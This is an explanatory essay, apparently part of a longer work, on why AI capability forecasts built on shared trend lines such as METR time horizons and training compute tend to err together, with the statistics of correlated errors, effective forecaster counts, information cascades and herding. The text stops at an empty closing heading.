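# Correlated errors in AI forecasts that rely on the same trends

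## The trend lines that many AI forecasts share

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how capable they will be at a given date. There are no past cases of human-level AI to count, so many forecasters instead fit a line to a quantity that has grown steadily for some years and extend it into the future. They often use the same few quantities, especially the length of software task that an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) can complete and the amount of computation that companies spend on training their leading models.

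Forecasts that extend the same trend line can all be wrong for the same reason. If ten groups use one line to predict when a milestone will be reached, and the line then becomes steeper, all ten dates will be too late. Agreement among these groups is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten groups that reached similar dates by separate methods.

Five organisations recur in this field. METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, publishes the task-length series. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks computing power and maintains an index of model capabilities. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds quantitative models of when AI will automate AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute runs studies that collect predictions from experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Metaculus is an online platform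 that combines forecasts from members of the public into one. The groups also read each other's work. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier.

### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wanted a unit that would stay meaningful as models improved, because ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become too easy to distinguish between models.

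The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single-step actions that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One of the short tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run much faster by rewriting its core for graphics chips.

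METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow worker raises it less than an ordinary mean. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates. The analysis treats all these lengths as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that this simplification changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

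AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Under METR's current procedure, each agent makes six independent attempts at every task, and human reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, or getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the work. This gives a set of success rates for each agent on tasks of known length.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task of length t is

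P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the fraction is exactly one half, and this is the crossing that METR reports. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a value of b of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks and 65% of one-hour tasks. The decline is gradual, and nothing special happens at the horizon itself.

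A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so agents should be compared with a freelancer on the first day. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Outside statisticians have also objected to the scale, including Fithian (2026), who argues in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI.

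METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 13 models, the earliest from 2019. The most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Along the fitted line, the horizon doubled about every seven months. This gave forecasters a simple rule, though Kwa and colleagues also noted a possible acceleration in 2024.

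In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and again found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but only 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards and 89 days for those released from 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

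### Training compute, effective compute and the capabilities index

The other much-used trend is growth in training compute, which is an input to AI development, whereas time horizons measure its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it matters because models trained with more of it have consistently performed better. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Fivefold annual growth means doubling every 5.2 months, and it compounds to a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

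Developers increased training compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth. The cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year, and computing performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply growth of about 5.2 times a year, close to the growth in compute, although the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

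The choice of period matters here as it does for time horizons. Epoch AI finds that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year when it counts from 2010 and includes models of all kinds. An earlier estimate, by Amodei and Hernandez, had compute doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. Extending that trend into the 2020s would have produced a large overestimate. There is also reason to doubt that the current trend can continue forever, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs that grow fivefold a year must therefore use an ever larger share of the world's chips or run for longer. Epoch AI still expects the trends to hold through 2030.

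Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, and effective compute counts these savings as if they were extra computation. It is training compute multiplied by the factor by which algorithms have improved since some base year. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result (an illustrative figure), effective compute grows tenfold. The algorithmic factor is much less certain than training compute. Analysts can estimate training compute from chips and running time, but they have to infer algorithmic progress, for instance from how much less computation a new method needs to match an old model's score. Forecasters who agree about training compute can therefore still disagree about effective compute, and those who agree about both may have taken their estimates from the same source.

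Epoch AI also publishes a measure of results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Epoch AI observes that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. The index gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps connects an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark covers both. Models that do better on harder benchmarks get a higher ECI.

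An ECI value means little by itself, but Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to the observed scores on each benchmark, and the curve converts the value into an expected score. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of about 142 at its medium setting. It scored 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-5 nano, whose ECI is three points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

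The highest ECI has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. So the index has already had one bend (a lasting change in a trend's growth rate), which came with a new training method.

### From a trend to a date

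A trend becomes a forecast once somebody picks a level that matters and asks when the line will reach it. A common choice is a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H after

D × log₂(H / H₀) months.

A forecast can start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which has a 50% horizon of about 5 hours. Going from 5 hours to 167 is a 33-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that takes about 35 months and gives a date of October 2028. If it doubles every four months, that takes about 20 months and gives July 2027. The two dates are 15 months apart only because the assumed doubling times differ.

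Other choices also change the forecast date. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A forecaster might also require 80% reliability, which would lower the starting point to about one hour, given the fivefold ratio.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
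| 5 hours (50% success) | 5.1 | 35 | 20 |
| 170 minutes (low end of the interval) | 5.9 | 41 | 24 |
| 729 minutes (high end of the interval) | 3.8 | 26 | 15 |
| 1 hour (80% success) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however distant the milestone is. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone arrives one doubling time later. An error in the slope, which sets the doubling time, stretches or shrinks the whole wait, so it shifts the date more when the milestone is further away. The doubling time is also the number that forecasters are most likely to borrow, since few of them could run METR's experiments themselves. The formula doesn't show what an AI with a one-month horizon could do in practice. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) calls speculation about the effects of such long horizons fraught, partly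 because most month-long human projects involve working with other people.

Forecasters can also choose a date and use the trend to estimate the level on that date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes doing this in January 2026. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and then made a judgement to raise the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. By early March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low.

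Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. For quantities that grow exponentially, it is the difference between their base-2 logarithms. An error of −1 then means that the forecast was half the outcome, as with a forecast of 20 hours against an outcome of 40, or 200 against 400. Without logarithms, the second error would be ten times as large as the first, although both forecasts were wrong by the same factor. The ECI rises linearly, so its forecast errors can be measured in points.

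An aggregate forecast combines several forecasts, for example by taking their mean or median. If the ten groups all start from 5 hours, assume a doubling time of seven months and look 28 months ahead, they expect four doublings, or 80 hours. If the doubling time is actually four months, the horizon doubles seven times and reaches 640 hours, so each group has an error of −3 doublings. Small differences in method might lead one group to forecast 60 hours and another 110, with errors of about −3.4 and −2.5. The median could still be 80 hours, too low by a factor of eight.

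## How correlated errors limit what an average can achieve

The ten groups in the example above gained almost nothing by pooling their forecasts, because they all used the same wrong doubling time. If each had estimated it separately, some estimates would probably have been too high and others too low, and part of the error would have cancelled. Most real groups of forecasters fall between these two cases. The correlation between their errors measures where they fall, and a short derivation gives the limit on how much averaging can help at each level of correlation.

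### The variance of an average

Suppose n forecasters answer many questions, and forecaster i makes an error eᵢ on each. Assume for now that each person's errors average zero in the long run and that everyone is equally accurate. The variance σ² is the average squared error, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error. The correlation ρ between two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always miss by the same amount in the same direction. Assume also that ρ is the same for every pair.

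The error of the average forecast is the average of the individual errors, (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring the sum produces n products of an error with itself and n(n−1) products of two different people's errors. Over many questions, an error times itself averages σ², and the product of two people's errors averages ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

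Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) derive this formula for surveys of economists in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, and Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, traces it to 1981 work by Robert Winkler. As the number of forecasters n grows, the term (1−ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but the term ρ stays the same, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this as a constant loss from correlation, which more experts do not reduce.

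For quantities that grow exponentially, σ is measured in doublings. Suppose a typical forecaster is wrong by one doubling, or a factor of 2. The average of ten independent forecasters would typically be wrong by 0.32 doublings, a factor of about 1.25. If ρ is 0.6, the average of ten is typically wrong by 0.80 doublings, a factor of 1.74. An unlimited number of forecasters would reduce that only to a factor of 1.71.

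Most of the possible gain comes from the first few forecasters. Adding one forecaster to a group of n reduces the variance by σ²(1−ρ)/[n(n+1)]. Diebold and colleagues point out that returns therefore diminish in the same pattern at every correlation, with an eleventh forecaster reducing the variance by only 1.8% as much as the second.

### The effective number of forecasters

Another way to express the result is to ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual group. The average of m independent forecasters has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

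m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ].

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". In the formula, when n is very large, the denominator is close to nρ, so m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
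|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to only 1.6, and adding ninety more raises that to just 1.7. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds. The limit applies to probabilities as well as point estimates. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derived the same expression, with the same ceiling of 1/ρ, for how much a group of similar experts improves on one expert's probability for an event.

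In practice, some pairs of forecasters have more in common than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula still holds if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ². The covariance of two errors is their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose ten equally accurate forecasters form two camps of five, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each camp and zero between camps. Each camp then counts as about 1.5 independent forecasters and the whole group as 2.9, compared with 1.6 if all ten belonged to one camp.

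By the same arithmetic, the gain from adding a forecast depends on how its errors relate to the others'. If ten forecasts come from a single camp, adding an eleventh from that camp raises the effective number by about 0.01. Adding an equally accurate forecast whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 0.3, even in a plain average that gives the new forecast a weight of one eleventh.

### Where the correlation comes from

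A simple model explains why errors would correlate at all. Each error is the sum of a part that everyone shares on that question and a part that belongs to one forecaster:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ.

Here c is the shared part, with variance C, and uᵢ is the private part, with variance U. The private parts are unrelated to each other and to c. One forecaster's total error variance is σ² = C + U. Two forecasters have only c in common, so the covariance of their errors is C, and the correlation is

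ρ = C / (C + U).

So ρ is the fraction of a typical forecaster's error variance that comes from the shared part. The error of the average is c plus the average of the private parts, and its variance is C + U/n. This is the earlier formula with C = ρσ² and U = (1−ρ)σ². Averaging reduces the variance from the private parts but doesn't change c. Diebold and colleagues use a version of this model in which the shared part can also persist from one quarter to the next, and they note that economists' information overlaps a great deal.

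In the ten-group example, the borrowed doubling time contributed a shared error of −3 doublings. Small differences in method added private errors of roughly −0.4 doublings for the group that forecast 60 hours and +0.5 for the group that forecast 110.

The effective number can mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of quality. Let C be 0.6 and U be 0.4, so that ten forecasters count as 1.6 and their average has a variance of 0.64. If each forecaster then adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every forecast, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the effective number rises to 2.7, but the variance of the average also rises, to 0.74. The effective number goes up because it compares the group with one of its own members, and the noise has made each member less accurate.

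### What the spread of forecasts can reveal

The correlation describes a group's record over many questions. For a single question there is an exact identity:

(average forecast − outcome)² = mean of (forecast − outcome)² − mean of (forecast − average forecast)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. This follows because each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the average forecast, plus the average forecast's own error. Squaring and averaging these sums eliminates the cross terms, since differences from an average add up to zero. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, credit the result to Scott Page, who named it the diversity prediction theorem.

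Three of the groups forecast 60, 80 and 110 hours, a spread of 0.13 when measured in doublings. If the outcome is 80 hours, the mean squared individual error is also about 0.13, and the squared error of the average is close to zero. If the outcome is 640 hours, the spread is still 0.13, but the mean squared individual error is 9.04. Subtracting the spread leaves a squared error of 8.91 for the average, so averaging removes about 1.4% of the mean squared individual error.

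In the shared-plus-private model, the expected spread is U(1−1/n). This doesn't involve C, so the spread can be used to estimate private error but not shared error. Forecasts cluster just as tightly when a large shared error has moved them all together as when all the forecasters are precise, and someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell which has happened.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari argue that a more varied group isn't necessarily more accurate, even though the identity has a minus sign in front of the spread, because the spread and the individual errors don't vary independently. A forecaster who moves away from the others widens the spread but may also move away from the truth. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari cite an earlier analysis of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which found no meaningful correlation between the spread of the forecasts and the error of their mean.

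Their own, larger study of that survey covered 15,455 cases in which economists predicted an indicator's value for a given quarter. The mean forecast was wrong by 20% on average, and a randomly chosen forecaster by about 22%. Using the median made little difference, and its errors had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the mean. The median protects against a few extreme forecasts, but a shared error moves the middle forecast along with all the others.

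### Agreement, bias, correlated error and overconfidence

A group can have any of these four without the others, although people often treat them as one problem. Agreement is how close the forecasts are to each other, and anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known.

Bias is a forecaster's average error over many questions, with its sign. If ten people's forecasts are on average one doubling too low, so is their combined forecast, and recruiting more people like them won't help. Yet the bias need not appear in ρ, because a standard correlation measures how errors vary around their own averages. With a common bias b, the expected squared error of the average becomes

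b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

An analyst who has seen enough past forecasts can estimate b and subtract it, but this doesn't work for a shared error that is positive on one question and negative on the next.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found both bias and correlated errors in three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) that gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All three put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 independent models.

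Averaging a group's forecasts can be worthwhile even when the group is biased. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) treat bias and correlation as separate terms in a crowd's error. They conclude that using a weighted average is almost always safer than trying to pick the best member. When they reanalysed an experiment in which people made biased predictions of sports results, they found that the crowd was not very accurate but still did better than its individual members.

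A forecaster is overconfident when their errors are larger than their stated uncertainty implies, as when only 60% of outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals. Forecasters with highly correlated errors can each state their own uncertainty correctly, but anyone who combines their forecasts as if they were independent will be overconfident about the average. For example, ten well-calibrated forecasters might each have a typical error of one doubling, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. An analyst who assumes independence would put a 90% interval of about half a doubling on either side of their average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that interval contains the outcome only 48% of the time. A correct 90% interval would extend 1.3 doublings each way.

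Kahn observed the same effect in simulations with up to ten experts giving probabilities. A rule that treated the experts as independent did as well as any other rule when they were independent. When their forecasts were correlated, its scores fell steeply as the number of experts grew.

### Errors that nobody could have avoided

Even perfect forecasters would be wrong together whenever something unforeseeable happened, so highly correlated errors don't necessarily mean that a group used a bad method or that its members copied each other. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) discusses such ideal forecasters and calls their predictions rational, honest or calibrated. An ideal prediction equals the expected outcome given what the forecaster knows.

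Suppose the outcome is the sum of three unrelated quantities, A, B and S, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One ideal forecaster knows only A and predicts A, and another knows only B and predicts B. Nobody can know S in advance. The first forecaster's error is −(B + S) and the second's is −(A + S), so each error has a variance of 2. Because both errors include S, they have a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, even though the forecasters have shared no evidence and have never spoken to each other.

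If both learn A and B, they will both predict A + B and both be wrong by exactly −S. The correlation between their errors rises to 1, while each person's error variance falls from 2 to 1. Better information can therefore make forecasters both more accurate and more correlated. The objection is correct on this point, since a high ρ is compatible with excellent forecasting.

The shared error has two parts. Unavoidable common error, S in the example, is what remains after the best possible use of the evidence available at the time. Avoidable common error comes from available evidence that everyone overlooked, or from a common assumption that the evidence already contradicted. If B was public and both forecasters ignored it, their errors from B were avoidable.

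Whether shared error is avoidable doesn't affect how much confidence an average deserves today, because adding similar forecasters reduces neither the avoidable nor the unavoidable part. It does matter for improving forecasts. Suppose σ² is 1, ρ is 0.6, and half of the shared variance is avoidable. If all ten forecasters remove the avoidable half, the variance of their average falls from 0.64 to 0.34, although the effective number of independent forecasters only rises from 1.6 to 2.1. The unavoidable half remains, so the forecast needs a wider interval to account for it.

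The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the shared error was avoidable, but a forecasting record sometimes does. Ideal forecasters' errors average zero over many questions, and nothing known at the time of the forecast would have predicted them. Repeated misses in the same direction therefore suggest avoidable error, as does a rival who did reliably better with the same public information.

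These signs were mostly absent in Clemen and Winkler's *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986), which compared forecasts of US gross national product from four econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The models' errors were very highly correlated, at 0.82 to 0.96. But none of the 32 average errors in the paper differed significantly from zero, and most correlations between errors in nearby quarters were small. Unavoidable shocks would produce roughly this pattern. All four models may still have left out some useful indicator, which these checks would not necessarily detect.

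When a trend bends, whether the resulting error is avoidable depends partly on who is forecasting. If a new training method causes the bend and only its developer knows about it, outsiders can't avoid the error, but the developer's staff may be able to. If published data already show a steeper slope and forecasters keep using the old one, they can avoid at least some of their error. One bend is weak evidence about anyone's method, however many people miss it. Ten forecasts that fail because of the same bend count as one shared miss, and a test for repeated misses needs several separate occasions.

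### Correlations measured among human forecasters

The best measurements come from economics, where the same people forecast the same quantities for years and soon find out whether they were right. Diebold and colleagues used data from late 1968 to mid-2023 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants at a time in recent decades. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, they estimated error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the one-quarter horizon, 40 forecasters would therefore be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Because the estimates treat errors as averaging zero, any lasting bias the forecasters shared would make the correlations look higher.

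| Forecasters | Quantity | Error correlation | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US professional forecasters | Economic growth | 0.80 to 0.84 | 1.2 |
| US professional forecasters | Inflation | 0.58 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Four econometric models | Gross national product | 0.82 to 0.96 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Three AI models | Metaculus yes-or-no questions | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

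Submitting forecasts separately isn't enough to make them independent, as the measured correlations show. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari had thought it reasonable to treat the forecasts in this survey as independent because participants don't see each other's current predictions. Averaging still helped, within the limits that the formula sets. Compared with one typical forecaster, an average of five reduced the mean squared error by 13% to 16% for growth and by 28% to 34% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues found little further improvement from averaging more than five to ten forecasters. Zarnowitz also found that the mean of an earlier group of more than 70 professional forecasters was more accurate over time than most of its members.

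Many figures from other fields are correlations between judgements rather than errors, so they don't belong in the formula for the effective number. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect values of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated annual page sales from the same five facts, with an average correlation of 0.60. Judgements can agree because they are all right. For example, two people who always predicted the exact outcome would have perfectly correlated judgements and no errors to correlate.

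On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because every error is measured against the same outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If two people independently gave random probabilities between 40% and 60% for coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Part of the 0.77 correlation that Spiro found among AI models must come from this effect, so the figure alone can't show that the models have the same flaws.

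The Metaculus community's forecasts are better evidence that some of the models' error was avoidable. Their mean squared error was 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models, although the community could follow the news and the models received only the question and some background. Spiro also cites earlier work by Mannes and colleagues for a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds. The economists' correlations are several times higher, so no single value describes human forecasters in general.

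A researcher would need AI forecasters' errors on many resolved questions to estimate their correlation in the same way. The economists' survey provides more than 50 years of quarterly results. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research has no error to measure until that happens, and then it provides only one error. Until a longer record exists, much of the evidence about dependence between forecasters has to come from how they arrive at their numbers.

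## Why forecasters err together: shared evidence, shared models and copying

Forecasters can make the same error because they use the same evidence, interpret it with the same model, or copy one another. Evidence here means facts, such as METR's estimate of a time horizon. A model is any assumption or method that turns facts into a forecast, such as the rule that the horizon doubles every seven months. Copying means that one person's forecast depends directly on another's. Copying includes deference, in which someone adopts the view of a person they think is better informed, and herding, in which someone moves their forecast closer to other people's than the information in those forecasts justifies.

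Forecasts alone seldom show whether their errors are correlated because of shared evidence, shared models or copying. Devenow and Welch (1996) point out that herding, in its most general sense, could mean any behaviour correlated across people, but that many investors may buy the same popular stock simply because they received the same news. To tell the causes apart, one has to ask how the forecasts would change if the evidence, the models or the other forecasts were different.

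| Source of shared error | Change to imagine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Each forecaster gets separate data of the same quality | Their errors become less alike |
| Shared model | Each forecaster gets separate data but keeps the same method | Their errors stay alike |
| Copying | One forecaster publishes a new number with no new evidence | The others' forecasts move |

Suppose METR halved its estimate of a model's time horizon. Every group that starts from that estimate and assumes a seven-month doubling time would postpone its dates by seven months, without copying each other. If one group instead moved its date a year earlier and gave no reason, a group that used only data would not react. In real cases, shared evidence is harder to distinguish from copying because forecasters usually publish a new number and new reasons together.

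Better data can correct an error in shared evidence, but correcting an error in a shared model requires a competing method. Copying is the easiest of the three to deal with, since a reader who knows about it can count the original and its copies as one forecast.

COVID-19 forecasts suggest how much a shared model can matter. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) groups forecasting models by how alike their errors were, and reports correlations often above 0.95 within a group but much weaker or even negative ones between groups. All the models were forecasting the same epidemic, so unforeseeable events alone can't explain this difference. Shared methods are a likelier reason, although models in the same group may also have used the same inputs. The official combined forecast achieved a 34% improvement, whereas combining unbiased models with unrelated errors would have achieved about 97%.

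### How an information cascade forms

Copying can mislead a whole group even if every member reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to reject it again. A third referee who knows of both rejections has a stronger reason.

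For example, suppose that forecasters take turns predicting whether AI will reach some milestone before or after 2030. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The two answers start out equally likely. Each forecaster hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who then finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin. The table shows each forecaster's probability of "before", and the resulting answer, if all earlier forecasters have said "before".

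| Forecaster | Private evidence points to "before" | Private evidence points to "after" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70%, says "before" | 30%, says "after" |
| Second | 84%, says "before" | 50%, tosses a coin |
| Third | 88%, says "before" | 57%, says "before" |

The second forecaster can infer the first one's evidence from the answer, and if their own evidence points the other way, the two cancel exactly. The third knows that the first had evidence for "before" and that the second probably did too. This puts the probability of "before" at 75%, and contrary private evidence lowers it only to 57%, so the third forecaster says "before" whatever their own evidence shows. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's answer and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence.

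With these numbers, a cascade starts after only two forecasters 79% of the time. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel and the third starts afresh. When each person's evidence is right with probability p, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that the eventual cascade is correct with probability

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is 75% here. A thousand forecasters could agree unanimously and still be wrong a quarter of the time. If eleven people answered without hearing each other and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 8% of the time.

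A cascade can also end suddenly, because it is based on so little evidence. A single public finding that pointed to "after", and was only as reliable as one person's evidence, would lower the shared probability from 75% to 57%. The next forecaster with private evidence for "after" would then forecast "after". An abrupt change of consensus may therefore mean only that the old consensus was based on little evidence.

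A slightly better-informed first speaker can make a group less accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls such people fashion leaders. If the first forecaster's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, all the later forecasters copy the first. The group is then right only 71% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone's evidence, including the first forecaster's, were right 70% of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of senior judges on the others.

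### Why numerical forecasts are different

A full cascade depends on coarse answers. Someone who can only say "before" or "after" may give the same answer despite contrary evidence, but a forecaster who gives a probability can move from 75% to 57%, and the next person can see the change. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't usually occur when people choose from a continuous range and their choices respond to their private evidence. They also show that learning continues if people can observe each other's evidence as well as their answers. Many AI forecasters publish numbers, data and reasoning, so a full cascade describes their work poorly. It fits better where people pass on only a label, such as "short timelines".

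Even without a cascade, averaging forecasts that people made in sequence can waste information. Suppose ten forecasters have equally good and independent private estimates. Each publishes the average of their own estimate and all the earlier private estimates, which they can work out from the published forecasts. The tenth forecast is then the average of all ten private estimates. Averaging the ten published forecasts is less accurate, equivalent to averaging only 5.9 independent estimates. It gives the first private estimate a weight of 29% and the tenth a weight of 1%, because the first affects every later forecast.

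### Reputation and contests

People may also copy to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputation can rationally imitate others' investments and ignore useful private information. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and neither knows their own ability. Able managers get informative signals, which tend to agree, and the rest get noise. Employers judge both managers after seeing the decisions and the outcome.

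In this example, half of all managers are able. Able managers all get the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and the others' signals are coin tosses. If both managers follow their signals, employers will estimate the second manager's chance of being able as follows.

| Second manager's decision | Same as the first manager's | Different from the first manager's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 47% |
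| Wrong | 53% | 20% |

When two managers decide in turn, the second gets a better reputation by being wrong along with the first than by being right alone. Two able managers would have received the same signal, so if they disagree, at least one of them is not able. If investing and not investing are equally likely to be right, a second manager whose signal conflicts with the first decision can expect a reputation of 58% by imitating it and 33% by dissenting. The second manager will therefore imitate the first, so the second decision adds no information.

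Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required able managers' signals to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose that investing already looks slightly better than not investing, and the first manager invests. If the second manager's signal is unfavourable, it cancels the first manager's favourable one, leaving the initial view that investing is more likely to be right. A second manager who wants to appear able will therefore invest, even if the signals are independent. So reputational herding could explain correlated errors among financial analysts without any common shock to the companies they study.

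Other incentives push forecasters apart. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, found that forecasts become "excessively differentiated" in a contest where the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize. Suppose ten people all think a time horizon has a 60% chance of reaching 80 hours and a 20% chance of reaching 160. If all ten forecast 80, they tie and each gets 10% of the prize. One who switches to 160 can expect at least 20%, despite believing that 80 is more likely.

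Contests widen the spread of forecasts beyond the real disagreement, whereas reputational herding narrows it. Forecasters who exaggerate to stand out should overreact to private information and underreact to public information. Professional economic forecasters show this pattern, including a weak reaction to central bank communication. People who forecast AI may face both pressures. A researcher may want to avoid looking eccentric to colleagues, while a commentator may gain more attention from one correct outlying prediction than from several ordinary ones. So the spread of a set of AI forecasts isn't enough to show whether the forecasters herded.

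### What happens when people see each other's estimates

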